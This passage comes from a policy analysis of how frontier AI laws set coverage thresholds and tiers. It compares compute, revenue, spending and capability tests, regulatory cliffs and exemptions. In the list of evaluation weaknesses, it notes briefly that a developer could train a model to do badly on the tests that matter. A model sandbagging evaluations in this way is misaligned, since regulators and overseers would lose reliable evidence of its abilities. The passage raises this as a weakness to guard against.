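The strengths of training compute as a measure are mostly practical. A developer can calculate it before training from the model's design and the amount of training data, and must do so anyway to budget for the run. An outside inspector can check the figure against a cloud company's bills without seeing the model. An Nvidia A100 chip performs at most 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week, so a bill for 10,000 such chips for one week rules out a run larger than about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP on those chips. A developer that owns its chips has no such bill, so the inspector needs access to its records.

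Compute predicts risk only loosely, because each step from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to danger adds error. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" for this reason. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The article also describes MegaSyn, a small drug-design model that produced tens of thousands of candidate poisons in less than six hours after researchers reversed its goal. Its compute would fall far below any threshold designed for large language models.

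The dollar cost of a given amount of training compute depends on whose prices the law uses and when. Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for a 10^26 run assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. At $3 an hour, the same run, which takes about 39 million chip-hours, would cost about $117 million. Under SB 1047's $100 million cost test, the run would have been covered only if chips rented for more than about $2.57 an hour. A developer might pay the public price, get a discount from a cloud company that has invested in it, or use its own chips and pay mainly for electricity and wear.

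SB 1047 calculated training cost using prices at the start of training. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger runs over time. Outsiders also struggle to verify cost. Published estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra range from $70 million to $290 million. A regulator could remove most of the dispute by publishing a single price each year for everyone to use, but the cost test would then be a compute threshold that moves with the published price, so a drafter might as well set the threshold in compute.

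Company-wide revenue is the easiest figure to check, because it appears in audited accounts and tax filings. The state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer knows its status on 1 January. Regulators can't learn anything about a company's models from its revenue, though, and revenue understates the resources of a developer funded by investors. How easily a company can manipulate the figure depends largely on how the law defines revenue and affiliates.

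AI development spending is a better guide to ability to pay, and it has some connection to risk, since the companies that spend most tend to build the most capable models. A company also knows its budget in advance. But it is hard to decide which spending counts. Listed companies report total research spending, but usually not the part that goes to general-purpose AI, and a company near the threshold could classify some engineers' salaries as product support. Spending ranks slightly above compute in the table, but that result is untested because no frontier AI law now in force uses spending as a measure.

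Obligations can also depend on the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act lists 10,000 registered business users as one sign that a general-purpose model has a high impact on the market. Counting users makes sense if the worry is that many businesses will fail together when a model they rely on fails, but a single user could cause a catastrophe of the kind the American laws describe. A developer also can't count users before release, and the developer of an openly released model may never be able to.

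Headcount is a poor measure of size for AI developers because a small staff can spend a great deal on chips. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might count as relatively small companies by this standard. Headcount works in some older laws, such as the American workplace safety rules that partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs.

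Tested capability comes closest to the actual danger. Evaluators either run a model through a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a score, or have experts try to get dangerous help from it, which is called red-teaming. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists five weaknesses of relying on either one:

- Results are hard to measure. Small changes in wording can change a score, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability.
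- Evaluators have no standard method, so two of them may choose different tests for the same ability.
- Outsiders need deep access to the model to check a result.
- A developer can choose favorable tests, or train a model to do badly on the ones that matter.
- The tests are expensive, and the answer comes only after the developer has paid for the training run.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler and the LawAI article both recommend compute thresholds, but only to trigger duties that cost little and are easy to undo, because compute is a crude measure. They think a more precise measure can justify expensive duties. Under their approach, a developer that crosses the compute threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. The law could also require a few precautions during training, as long as the developer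 can drop them if the tests show they aren't needed. Heim and Koessler compare this with American environmental practice, where a concentration of contaminants above a set level leads to a full risk assessment.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions whether compute is a usable proxy for risk and warns that the thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy, citing Hooker, but they argue that a first filter can be crude because it is only used to decide which models deserve a closer look.

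That reply answers only half of the objection. Catching a harmless model only makes its developer pay for some tests, but if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody is obliged to run the tests that would have revealed the danger. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this gap more pressing. It improved by using more compute on each answer, and its small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding while almost certainly staying below 10^26 operations.

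Arnold and Bernardo argue that, for any fixed amount of compute spent on answering, a model with more training compute still tends to do better. The largest runs should therefore remain the most likely place for a new dangerous ability to appear first. This is convincing for abilities that nobody has seen before, but less reassuring about abilities that appeared two years ago and have since spread to cheaper models.

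Counting the compute has also become harder. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent for any large model that they knew of. A year later, industry observers estimated that the stages after pre-training made up 10 to 20 percent of the total and expected that share to grow. California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which now looks better than counting pre-training alone.

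### Covering developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing coverage on a company's spending rather than on its models. They would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they would also consider counting only compute spending. Their threshold is about three times as high per year as the federal bill's threshold for large developers, which is $1 billion over 36 months.

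Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that nobody can say precisely what training compute includes. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or try a new technique that turns out not to help. Lawmakers have to decide whether each of these counts, and different jurisdictions may decide differently. To some extent they already have. The EU AI Act's recitals count compute used to generate synthetic data, while California's definition doesn't mention it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to use such gaps to keep their models just under the threshold, and regulators to respond with intrusive audits that do little for safety.

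The rest of their case concerns where the danger comes from. Some of it has little to do with any particular model:

- A foreign government could steal an unpublished training method that a lab guards badly.
- An employee could sabotage the lab's internal safety systems.
- A lab could combine a highly capable model that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker one that knows a lot.

A rule about each model's properties can miss all of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI labs to banks, which American regulators supervise partly as companies because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulators approve products because a batch of medicine mostly stays as it was when it left the factory. A rule about companies also avoids having to define a "new model", since the law can require a covered developer to report regularly on any major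 new abilities it has found in its systems.

They address two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among several legal entities. They reply that courts and banking regulators have long had ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier an attempt would be easy to spot. They largely concede the second objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. They say the leading firms would still need their own rules, but admit having no very good answer for everyone else.

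Their proposal also mostly shifts the counting problem rather than removing it. Their sample text covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models with broad abilities comparable to human thinking, so accountants would have to decide which projects have that aim. I expect this to matter less than disputes over compute, because only firms whose spending is near $1 billion would gain from contesting those decisions, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

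Bommasani and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month earlier. They advised against generic thresholds based on company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small company can build an influential and possibly risky model, so a size threshold might miss important developers. It might also catch large companies in other industries that were only trying AI out. Bommasani and colleagues also advised against using compute alone, and thought it might work best as an initial filter. Their main advice was to choose a measure that fits the purpose of the rule. A revenue or headcount threshold may be right for protecting start-ups, while capability test results are better suited to preventing misuse of a dangerous ability.

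The difficulty with this advice is that frontier laws have two purposes, to reduce risk and to spare firms that can't afford the duties, and one number is unlikely to serve both. SB 53 uses compute for the first purpose and revenue for the second. A company-wide revenue test is the kind of measure the report warned about, but pairing it with compute removes one of the two problems, since a large retailer trying out a chatbot won't have trained a model past 10^26 operations. The other problem remains, because a small company with a dangerous model still escapes the heavier duties.

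### Newsom's case for judging actual risk

In vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom questioned whether size should be a basis for regulation at all. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) described a choice between a threshold based on cost and computation and an evaluation of a system's actual risks regardless of either. Besides warning about small specialized models, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

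Senator Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Addressing the first complaint would mean exempting large models that do simple work, and addressing the second would mean covering small models. The two complaints are consistent if the law judges each system's risk individually, but Newsom didn't explain in the message how a developer or an inspector would do that.

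The complaint about use is the weaker of the two. It fits harms such as biased hiring, which depend on how a company uses a model and which other laws can address, but it fits catastrophic misuse poorly. A shop may use a general-purpose model to answer customers' questions while someone else asks the same model for help with a weapon, and anyone who steals the weights can use them for any purpose.

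The complaint about small models is stronger, as MegaSyn shows. One remedy is a lower threshold for biology models, like the one in Executive Order 14110, but Heim and Koessler were unsure it would work. They note that specialized biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to be useful would cover many developers. Data quality also matters much more for these tools, so compute predicts their abilities less well. The better response to Newsom is probably to keep the compute threshold for general-purpose models and add a separate rule for specialized biological tools, based on what they do.

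### Defining the frontier by capability

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) proposes that Congress replace the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations with a definition based on the abilities that matter to the risks in these laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would develop the definition, consult industry, and update it regularly. The article argues that 10^26 never had a strong technical basis. No model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration chose it in 2023, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also make smaller models that keep much of a larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

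Both criticisms are fair, and the second matters more for safety. But the proposal has the problems with testing described above, the worst of which is timing. A developer that learns its status only from test results can't prepare for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous abilities trigger the law, developers have a reason not to look for them. A defender of the Center's proposal could reply that a federal body could run the tests, which would help with the incentive but wouldn't tell developers their status any earlier.

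The proposal also leaves open what "frontier" should mean. Toner and Fist, reporting on workshops that two Washington research centers held in 2023, distinguished models at the cutting edge from models above a fixed level of danger. A definition tied to the cutting edge drops older models as better ones appear, while one tied to danger keeps covering them, so the number of covered models grows. The Center wants the category to stay small and to follow abilities relevant to catastrophic risk. If cheap models become able to help with biological weapons, a definition that covers them can't also keep the category small.

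Capability tests are still useful for duties that begin at release. For example, a law could require developers to test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to add stronger safeguards before selling it if the results are bad. Developers would know from the start that they must run the tests, and a harmless model would lead to no further cost. They would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, because the law would require the tests whatever the results. This is essentially Heim and Koessler's two-stage design.

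### Joining measures with AND or OR

No single measure does well on all five tests, so most drafts combine measures. Whether a rule joins its thresholds with AND or OR matters as much as the thresholds themselves. A rule that joins two thresholds with AND covers only developers that meet both, so it burdens fewer firms but leaves more gaps than a rule that uses OR, which covers developers that meet either one.

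Suppose that each of two measures misses a share m of the developers that the law should cover, and wrongly catches a share f of those it should leave alone. If their errors are independent, the combined rules err as follows:

| Rule | Share wrongly missed | Share wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 − (1 − m)² | f² |
| OR | m² | 1 − (1 − f)² |

Suppose each of two measures misses 20 percent of the developers a rule should cover and wrongly catches 10 percent of the others, and that these errors are independent. A rule that requires a developer to exceed both thresholds (AND) misses 36 percent of the developers it should cover and wrongly catches 1 percent of the others. A rule that requires exceeding only one (OR) misses 4 percent and wrongly catches 19 percent. In practice the measures are correlated, because companies that train large models also tend to have money, so the differences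 will usually be smaller. An AND rule is also easier to avoid, because a developer can escape it by staying under either threshold, but has to stay under both to escape an OR rule.

SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this combination as a way to cover the largest developers and riskiest models without burdening smaller companies. Its clearest gap is the well-funded start-up described earlier, which has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but has almost no revenue. Such a lab might, for example, have spent $1.5 billion on AI in the past year and taken in $10 million from customers.

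| Rule for the heavier duties | Covers this lab? |
|---|---|
| Compute AND revenue above $500 million (the state laws) | No |
| Compute AND revenue above $50 million AND spending of at least $1 billion (the federal bill's large tier) | No |
| Compute AND (revenue above $500 million OR spending of at least $1 billion) | Yes |
| Spending above $1 billion alone (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Yes |
| Compute OR revenue above $500 million | Yes, along with every company above $500 million in revenue |

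The federal bill's result is hard to justify. A developer that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit, so the spending test already exempts the firms that can't. The extra revenue condition only exempts developers that have raised a lot of money and sold little. California's result conflicts with the state's stated aim. Section 22757.14 requires the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a large frontier developer focused on "well-resourced" developers, which this lab plainly is. The department could recommend adding a spending test as an alternative to revenue, as in the table's third rule, without changing the compute threshold.

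That rule still leaves out a developer whose dangerous model falls below 10^26 operations. The EU addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below its compute threshold that have equivalent abilities or impact. It also lets developers above the threshold contest their status. Toner and Fist describe these as two ways to correct a rough threshold. Both require a regulator with the staff and expertise to judge individual models, and both make coverage less predictable. For example, a small developer under the EU's threshold can't be sure before training that the duties won't apply to it.

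## Setting the tiers: stepping obligations up without a cliff

If all of a law's duties start at a single size threshold, a developer just above it pays far more to comply than one just below it. This jump in cost is a cliff, which economists call a notch, and it gives some firms a reason to stay small. How many firms it affects depends on what the duties cost and how much profit a firm would give up by staying small.

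### The size of a cliff

Let L be the revenue line, C the yearly cost of the duties above it, and m the profit a firm keeps from each extra dollar of revenue. Take a firm that would naturally earn R, which is somewhat more than L. If it crosses the line, it earns m(R − L) in extra profit and pays C. If it holds its revenue at L, it forgoes the profit and avoids the cost. Holding back pays whenever

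m(R − L) < C, or R < L + C/m

With C at $10 million and m at 25 percent, C/m is $40 million. A $500 million threshold therefore gives a firm a reason to stay below it if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $540 million. A firm heading for $510 million would make $2.5 million in extra profit by crossing the threshold but incur $10 million in costs.

| Yearly cost of the duties | 10% margin | 25% margin | 50% margin |
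|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | up to $530 million | up to $512 million | up to $506 million |
| $10 million | up to $600 million | up to $540 million | up to $520 million |

The $10 million figure is cautious because the routine duties in the American laws probably cost a few million dollars at most. The margin here is the profit on additional sales, which can be high even at a lab whose research spending makes it lose money overall. So the cliff at $500 million is probably narrower than $40 million for most AI developers.

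A $10 million cost creates the same $40 million range wherever the line is. But at a $100 million line, a firm would have to give up as much as 29 percent of its potential revenue to stay below, compared with 7 percent at a $500 million line. The proportion matters because a firm can reduce its revenue by a few percent by delaying a contract, but reducing it by a quarter would require substantial changes to its business.

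### Evidence that firms stay below the line

French law places extra obligations on firms with 50 or more employees, such as setting up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. In 2000, France had 416 manufacturing firms with exactly 49 employees and only 160 with exactly 50. The United States has no similar bulge just below 50 employees.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of these rules. In their model, more talented managers run larger firms, and the rules change how large a firm each manager chooses to run. They found that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor and cost the economy 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most, large firms lost somewhat, and small firms gained.

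The 3.4 percent is a poor guide to what an AI threshold would do. More than half of it depends on French wages being slow to fall. It also reflects rules that apply to every sizeable employer in the country, while the frontier laws cover perhaps a dozen companies. Even for France, the effect on firm size may be modest. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), in *How much do legal size-contingent thresholds impact the size distribution*, estimated that smoothing out the thresholds would lower the share of firms with fewer than ten employees by 0.4 percentage points and raise the shares with 10 to 19 and 20 to 250 employees by 0.2 points each.

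Some of the bulge may also come from misreporting. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) asked whether firms declare fewer staff than they have to get around the law. If some do, the bulge overstates how much growth the threshold prevents. Audited revenue is harder to misreport, though a company can still time its contracts to stay under a threshold.

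American securities law is a closer parallel, because the costly duty there was also an audit. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have an auditor check their internal financial controls. Regulators enforced it from late 2004 on companies whose public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, was at least $75 million, and repeatedly postponed it for smaller ones. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that companies with a reason to stay below the line invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, reported lower earnings and released more bad news than comparison companies. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu later found companies crowding below several such float thresholds, and estimated from the size of the crowding that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1 percent of its market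 value.

That estimate uses a method that the economist Henrik Kleven helped to develop. The researcher fits a smooth curve to the number of firms at each size, leaving out sizes near the threshold, and compares it with the actual numbers. The excess of firms just below the threshold and the shortage just above it show how far firms will hold back to avoid the rule. That distance is C/m, so multiplying it by the margin gives an estimate of C. If firms that would have earned up to $540 million held back, and they kept 25 cents of each extra dollar, then they must see the duties as costing about $10 million. Regulators could not use this method on frontier developers because there are too few of them to form a curve.

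Kleven's work also shows that many people don't respond to a cliff at all. In 2013, Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied Pakistan's income tax, under which a small rise in income could trigger a higher rate on the whole amount and reduce take-home pay. Taxpayers' incomes clustered sharply just below these points. Yet most of the taxpayers who would have been better off earning slightly less stayed where they were, probably because they hadn't noticed or couldn't adjust their income so precisely. An AI company with lawyers on staff will notice the threshold, but it may find its revenue just as hard to control precisely.

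### Why fast-growing labs may not respond

The French and American firms in these studies mostly grew slowly, so staying below the threshold could save them money for years. A firm that grows 10 percent a year takes almost ten months to go from $500 million in revenue to $540 million, while a lab whose revenue triples each year takes less than four weeks.

Suppose a lab would have $900 million in revenue this year. To stay at $500 million, it would have to turn away $400 million in sales. At a 25 percent margin, it would give up $100 million in profit to save $10 million in compliance costs, and it would face the same choice next year with more at stake. The lab would also only postpone the one-time compliance costs, such as building an incident-reporting system. Putting off a $5 million expense for a year is worth about $500,000 at an interest rate of 10 percent.

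If such a lab were about to end the year with $505 million in revenue, it could still keep its lighter status for another year by signing a $10 million contract in January instead of December. It would rarely be that close to the line, though. If revenue triples every year and the year-end figure could fall anywhere along that path, the chance of it landing within 2 percent above the line is about 1 in 55.

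Under the state laws, a company outside AI that already earns more than $500 million faces a cliff at the compute threshold, because it takes on all the heavier duties at once when it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, retailers and hospital systems, and argues that SB 53 discourages them from building frontier models.

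Those companies could also avoid the duties by using slightly less compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, stopping a run at 10^26 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26 raises a model's loss by about 0.5 percent, which few customers would notice. In practice, most of these companies will license someone else's model, as *More on SB 53* also predicts, so few of them would train a model large enough to reach the cliff. The federal bill works better here because a retailer that spends $100 million on one large run would fall far short of the bill's $1 billion spending test and would owe only transparency and incident reports.

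### When lighter duties for small firms are efficient

Economists generally dislike size thresholds, as *More on SB 53* says, because they impose different costs on firms that do the same thing. But the economic case for them is respectable. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) analyzed taxes meant to reduce harm to third parties, where collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. They showed that when larger firms can comply more cheaply per unit of output, a tiered rule can in some circumstances be Pareto-superior to a uniform one, making someone better off and nobody worse off.

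Pollution is the easiest case. Suppose that each ton a factory produces does $10 of harm, and that a rule halves the harm but costs every factory $100,000 a year in paperwork. The rule prevents $5 of harm per ton, so its benefit exceeds its cost only at factories that produce more than 20,000 tons a year. Exempting smaller factories is efficient because each does little damage but would pay the same fixed cost as a large one.

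This reasoning depends on harm growing with size. If a small factory emitted something far more toxic, the exemption would protect the worst polluter. Exemptions can also backfire by moving production to exempt firms, which can charge less because they don't pay for the harm they cause. If compliance costs grow in proportion to output, small firms carry no special burden, so there is little reason to exempt them.

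The calculation looks different for the catastrophic risks the frontier laws address. Suppose the heavier duties cost a developer $3 million a year and cost the regulator $1 million to administer. They are worth imposing if they reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points. The developer's revenue matters only as a rough sign of how many people use the model and might misuse it.

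Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a risk-based system whose requirements vary with the developer's size. Size-based requirements match risk only where size predicts it, and the bill's financial tests mainly reflect ability to pay. Tiering theory therefore supports using those tests to decide who must meet duties with a high fixed cost, such as audits, but gives little support for using them to exempt developers from cheap duties, such as reporting an incident.

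### Ways to soften the step

The most direct remedy is to split one large step into several small ones. If a law replaces a single $10 million step with four steps of $2.5 million, spaced well apart, firms hold back over a $10 million range of sales at each step instead of a single $40 million range. If firms are spread evenly by size, the same number hold back, but each gives up an average of $5 million in sales instead of $20 million. Splitting a cliff into k equal steps cuts the lost output to 1/k of what it was. Each new threshold brings disputes about which firms are above it, so there is little point in going far beyond three or four tiers.

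Tiers work best when they are cumulative, so that a growing developer adds to what it already does. Under SB 53's transparency report requirement, for example, a developer that crosses the size threshold only adds risk summaries to a document it already publishes.

A drafter can also attach duties whose cost rises with size. For example, a developer could be required to spend 0.5 percent of its revenue above $500 million on outside testing, up to a maximum of $10 million. It would spend $200,000 at $540 million in revenue and the full $10 million at $2.5 billion. A developer that keeps more than half a cent of each extra dollar would not gain by staying below $500 million. The EU's Digital Services Act applies this principle to the supervisory fee for very large platforms, which is based on their number of users and capped at 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income.

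Some duties, such as writing a safety framework, can't be imposed in part, but a law can make many others gradual by varying their frequency or depth. It could require an audit every three years from developers with revenue between $500 million and $1 billion, and every year from those with more. Penalties can also scale with revenue. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a frontier developer that breaks the transparency rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, whether it earns $5 million a year or $50 billion. That amount could ruin the smaller company and have little effect on the larger one. A maximum set as a percentage of revenue would be fairer to the smaller company and a stronger deterrent to the larger one.

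The remaining devices concern when a developer's status changes. Under the European Commission's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises, which the AI Act uses, a company that crosses the limits on staff or finances in either direction changes status only if it does so in two consecutive accounting periods. France went further in 2019 for many of its headcount thresholds, deciding that a firm must exceed the threshold for five years in a row before the obligations apply.

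Delays like these suit firms whose size fluctuates around a threshold, but they give a fast-growing lab extra years in the lighter tier. Two hypothetical developers show the difference under a $500 million threshold. The fast-growing lab earns $67 million in 2026, $200 million in 2027, $600 million in 2028 and $1.8 billion in 2029. The steady firm earns $470 million in 2025, $480 million in 2026, $520 million in 2027, $490 million in 2028 and $530 million in 2029.

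| Rule | Fast lab | Steady firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the previous calendar year | Covered from 2029 | Covered in 2028, exempt in 2029, covered again in 2030 |
| Average of the previous three years | Covered from 2030 | Covered from 2030 |
| Above the line two years in a row | Covered from 2030 | Still exempt in 2030 |
| One year above to enter, two years below to leave | Covered from 2029 | Covered from 2028 onward |

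The European rule would leave the fast lab in the lighter tier throughout 2029, a year in which it earns $1.8 billion. For a law about catastrophic risk, that is a serious gap to accept in order to spare the steady firm some changes of status. Quick entry and slow exit avoid both problems. American securities regulators used a similar rule, under which a company that had passed the $75 million float line kept its status until its float fell below $50 million. The disadvantage is a wider cliff. If one year above the line brings at least two years of duties, the steady firm saves 2C by staying below, so the range in which it has a reason to hold back doubles to $80 million. That seems acceptable, because few frontier developers are likely to have steady revenue near the line.

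A grace period gives a newly covered developer time to comply, which matters most if it has no safety program. It barely affects the incentive to stay small, because a 90-day delay, for example, saves the developer only about a quarter of the first year's cost. Grace periods suit work that takes time to prepare, such as a framework. They make much less sense for incident reports, since a theft of model weights is just as serious in a developer's first month over the threshold as it is later.

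### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The federal bill combines several of these devices. Its large tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, and its very large tier at $5 billion and $10 billion. A developer's status on the first day of each month depends on its and its affiliates' combined totals for the preceding 36 months. Section 6 makes the duties cumulative.

Suppose a lab opens in January 2027 and trains a model using more than 10^26 operations in 2028. Its monthly AI spending is $10 million in 2027, $30 million in 2028 and $60 million in 2029. Its monthly revenue is zero in 2027, $1 million in 2028 and $5 million in 2029. Suppose also that the bill has been in force for more than a year by then.

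| Date | Revenue in the preceding 36 months | AI spending in the preceding 36 months | Large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2029 | $12 million | $480 million | No |
| 1 September 2029 | $52 million | $960 million | No |
| 1 October 2029 | $57 million | $1.02 billion | Yes |

The lab would have until 30 December, 90 days later, to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register with the Commerce Department. Its revenue of $60 million for the year would still be far below the $500 million threshold for the heavier tier under the state laws.

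Under the rolling window, this lab would gain little from avoidance. It could delay a $25 million chip purchase in September to stay below $1 billion, but by 1 November its total would be about $1.08 billion. Under a calendar-year test, the same delay at the end of December would keep the lab in the lighter tier for a full year.

A 36-month window favors growing labs slightly, because their early years pull down the total. A lab with constant spending reaches a $1 billion total at $333 million a year. If a lab's spending triples every year, the last 12 months make up nine-thirteenths of the three-year total, so it reaches $1 billion once its latest year's spending is about $692 million. At that growth rate, the lab enters the tier about eight months after its annual spending passes $333 million.

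The bill's definition of AI-related development spending covers money paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts. A company therefore can't keep a $1 billion purchase of training chips below the threshold by spreading the expense over five years of depreciation. But because security and evaluation count, a lab near the threshold moves closer to it by spending more on safety tests. The sums are probably too small to change anyone's decisions, though a drafter could easily leave safety spending out of the total.

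The 90-day deadline is the weakest part of the design. A new entrant must publish its framework and retain an auditor by the same day, so it has to hire someone to audit its compliance with a document it has only just published. It would be better to require the framework after 90 days and the first audit a year later, when the auditor would have something to examine. The bill's "first qualifies" wording also appears to grant the 90 days only once, so a developer that drops out of the tier and later returns would get no new preparation period. The definitions also don't specify how long large status lasts. A developer near the threshold could in principle change tiers from month to month, with no rule on what happens to an audit already under way. A minimum term of 12 months would settle that.

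The upper step adds the heaviest duty in the bill. A very large developer must retain an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The assessor reports at least every six months, and the developer has 14 days to respond to each report with the corrections it has made or plans to make. The cost is unknown, but if it were $20 million a year, a developer just inside the tier would pay about 1.2 percent of its average yearly revenue and 0.6 percent of its average yearly AI spending. At a 25 percent profit margin, a firm would gain by staying under the line only if its revenue would otherwise exceed it by less than about $80 million a year, which is under 5 percent of the $1.67 billion in average yearly revenue at the threshold. So even a fairly expensive duty creates only a small cliff when it starts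 at this size.

The cumulative rule creates some duplication for very large developers. Each must still undergo the yearly audit of whether it follows its framework, and its licensed assessor must also judge whether it does. Counting the assessor's report as the audit would make the step up to this tier smaller without weakening oversight.

The distance between the two tiers is harder to defend. The spending threshold rises tenfold and the revenue threshold a hundredfold, so a developer that spends $9 billion on AI over three years has the same duties as one that spends $1 billion. An intermediate tier at around $3 billion, with an assessor's review every two years, would fill much of the gap.

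### How California's revenue line moved

SB 53 went through three versions of its coverage test in the summer of 2025, and each changed the cliff in obligations. The 8 July text used compute alone, so anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" subject to every obligation in the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), then proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million. Because the bill had no lower tier at the time, a developer below $100 million would have had no reporting or transparency duties under it.

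The September text raised the threshold to $500 million and created the lighter tier, which requires a short transparency report and incident reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The amendments also dropped the independent audit and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The change therefore moved a developer with $300 million in revenue from the full set of duties to the light one, and gave a few duties to a start-up with $20 million, which would have had none under the July proposal. The cliff became smaller for three reasons: the threshold was higher, the duties above it cost less, and developers below it already did part of the work. The lighter tier was probably the most valuable of these changes for safety, because it gives the state incident reports from every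 frontier developer.

Raising the line to $500 million was a cruder way to satisfy opponents. It freed developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from writing a safety framework, which costs much less than the audit that the legislature was removing anyway. If the framework cost $1 million a year, a developer at the $100 million line would spend 1 percent of its revenue on it. At a 25 percent margin, $4 million in extra revenue would cover that cost, so the cliff would be narrow. California could have kept the framework duty at $100 million and required the audit only above $500 million.

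The final law also kept the calendar-year test, which is simple to check but slow to reclassify fast-growing developers. A lab that earns $400 million in 2026 and $1.6 billion in 2027 remains in the lighter tier until January 2028. A second trigger that classifies a developer as large 90 days after its current-year revenue passes $500 million would shorten that delay by months and leave the test unchanged for everyone else.

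## Writing exemptions for small firms, researchers and open models

An exemption relieves a named group of duties that would otherwise apply, whereas a tier sorts developers by a number. The argument for exempting small companies is that they have little revenue over which to spread fixed costs. Universities rarely sell what they build, and developers who publish their models' weights have already disclosed part of what a regulator would ask for. None of these reasons means that a group's models are harmless, so drafters should choose the kind of relief as carefully as they choose who gets it.

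### Four kinds of relief

A law can exempt a group completely, give it lighter duties, give it more time, or help it comply.

| Relief | Example | Saving to the developer | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | $50 million revenue floor in the June 2026 federal draft | The whole compliance cost | The regulator learns nothing, even after an accident |
| Lighter duties | Shorter technical documentation for small firms in the EU | Part of the paperwork | Small, if the short form keeps the important questions |
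| More time | Postponed dates for the EU's high-risk rules | Yearly costs during the delay, plus interest on one-time costs | No protection until the new date |
| Help with compliance | Templates, supervised testing, lower fees | Staff time and fees | Close to none, though taxpayers pay |

Extra time to comply saves firms less than it appears to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The top estimates quoted earlier were €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. On those figures, a firm with no such system saves about €95,000 in maintenance over the 16 months and, at 10 percent interest, about €44,000 on the set-up cost, but it still has to pay the €330,000.

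The Omnibus entered into force less than a week before the old deadline and gave this delay to companies of every size. ACT, the app developers' trade group, had argued that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, and it welcomed the changes in *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026). But small companies that had prepared on time had already spent most of the money, so the delay helped unprepared companies most.

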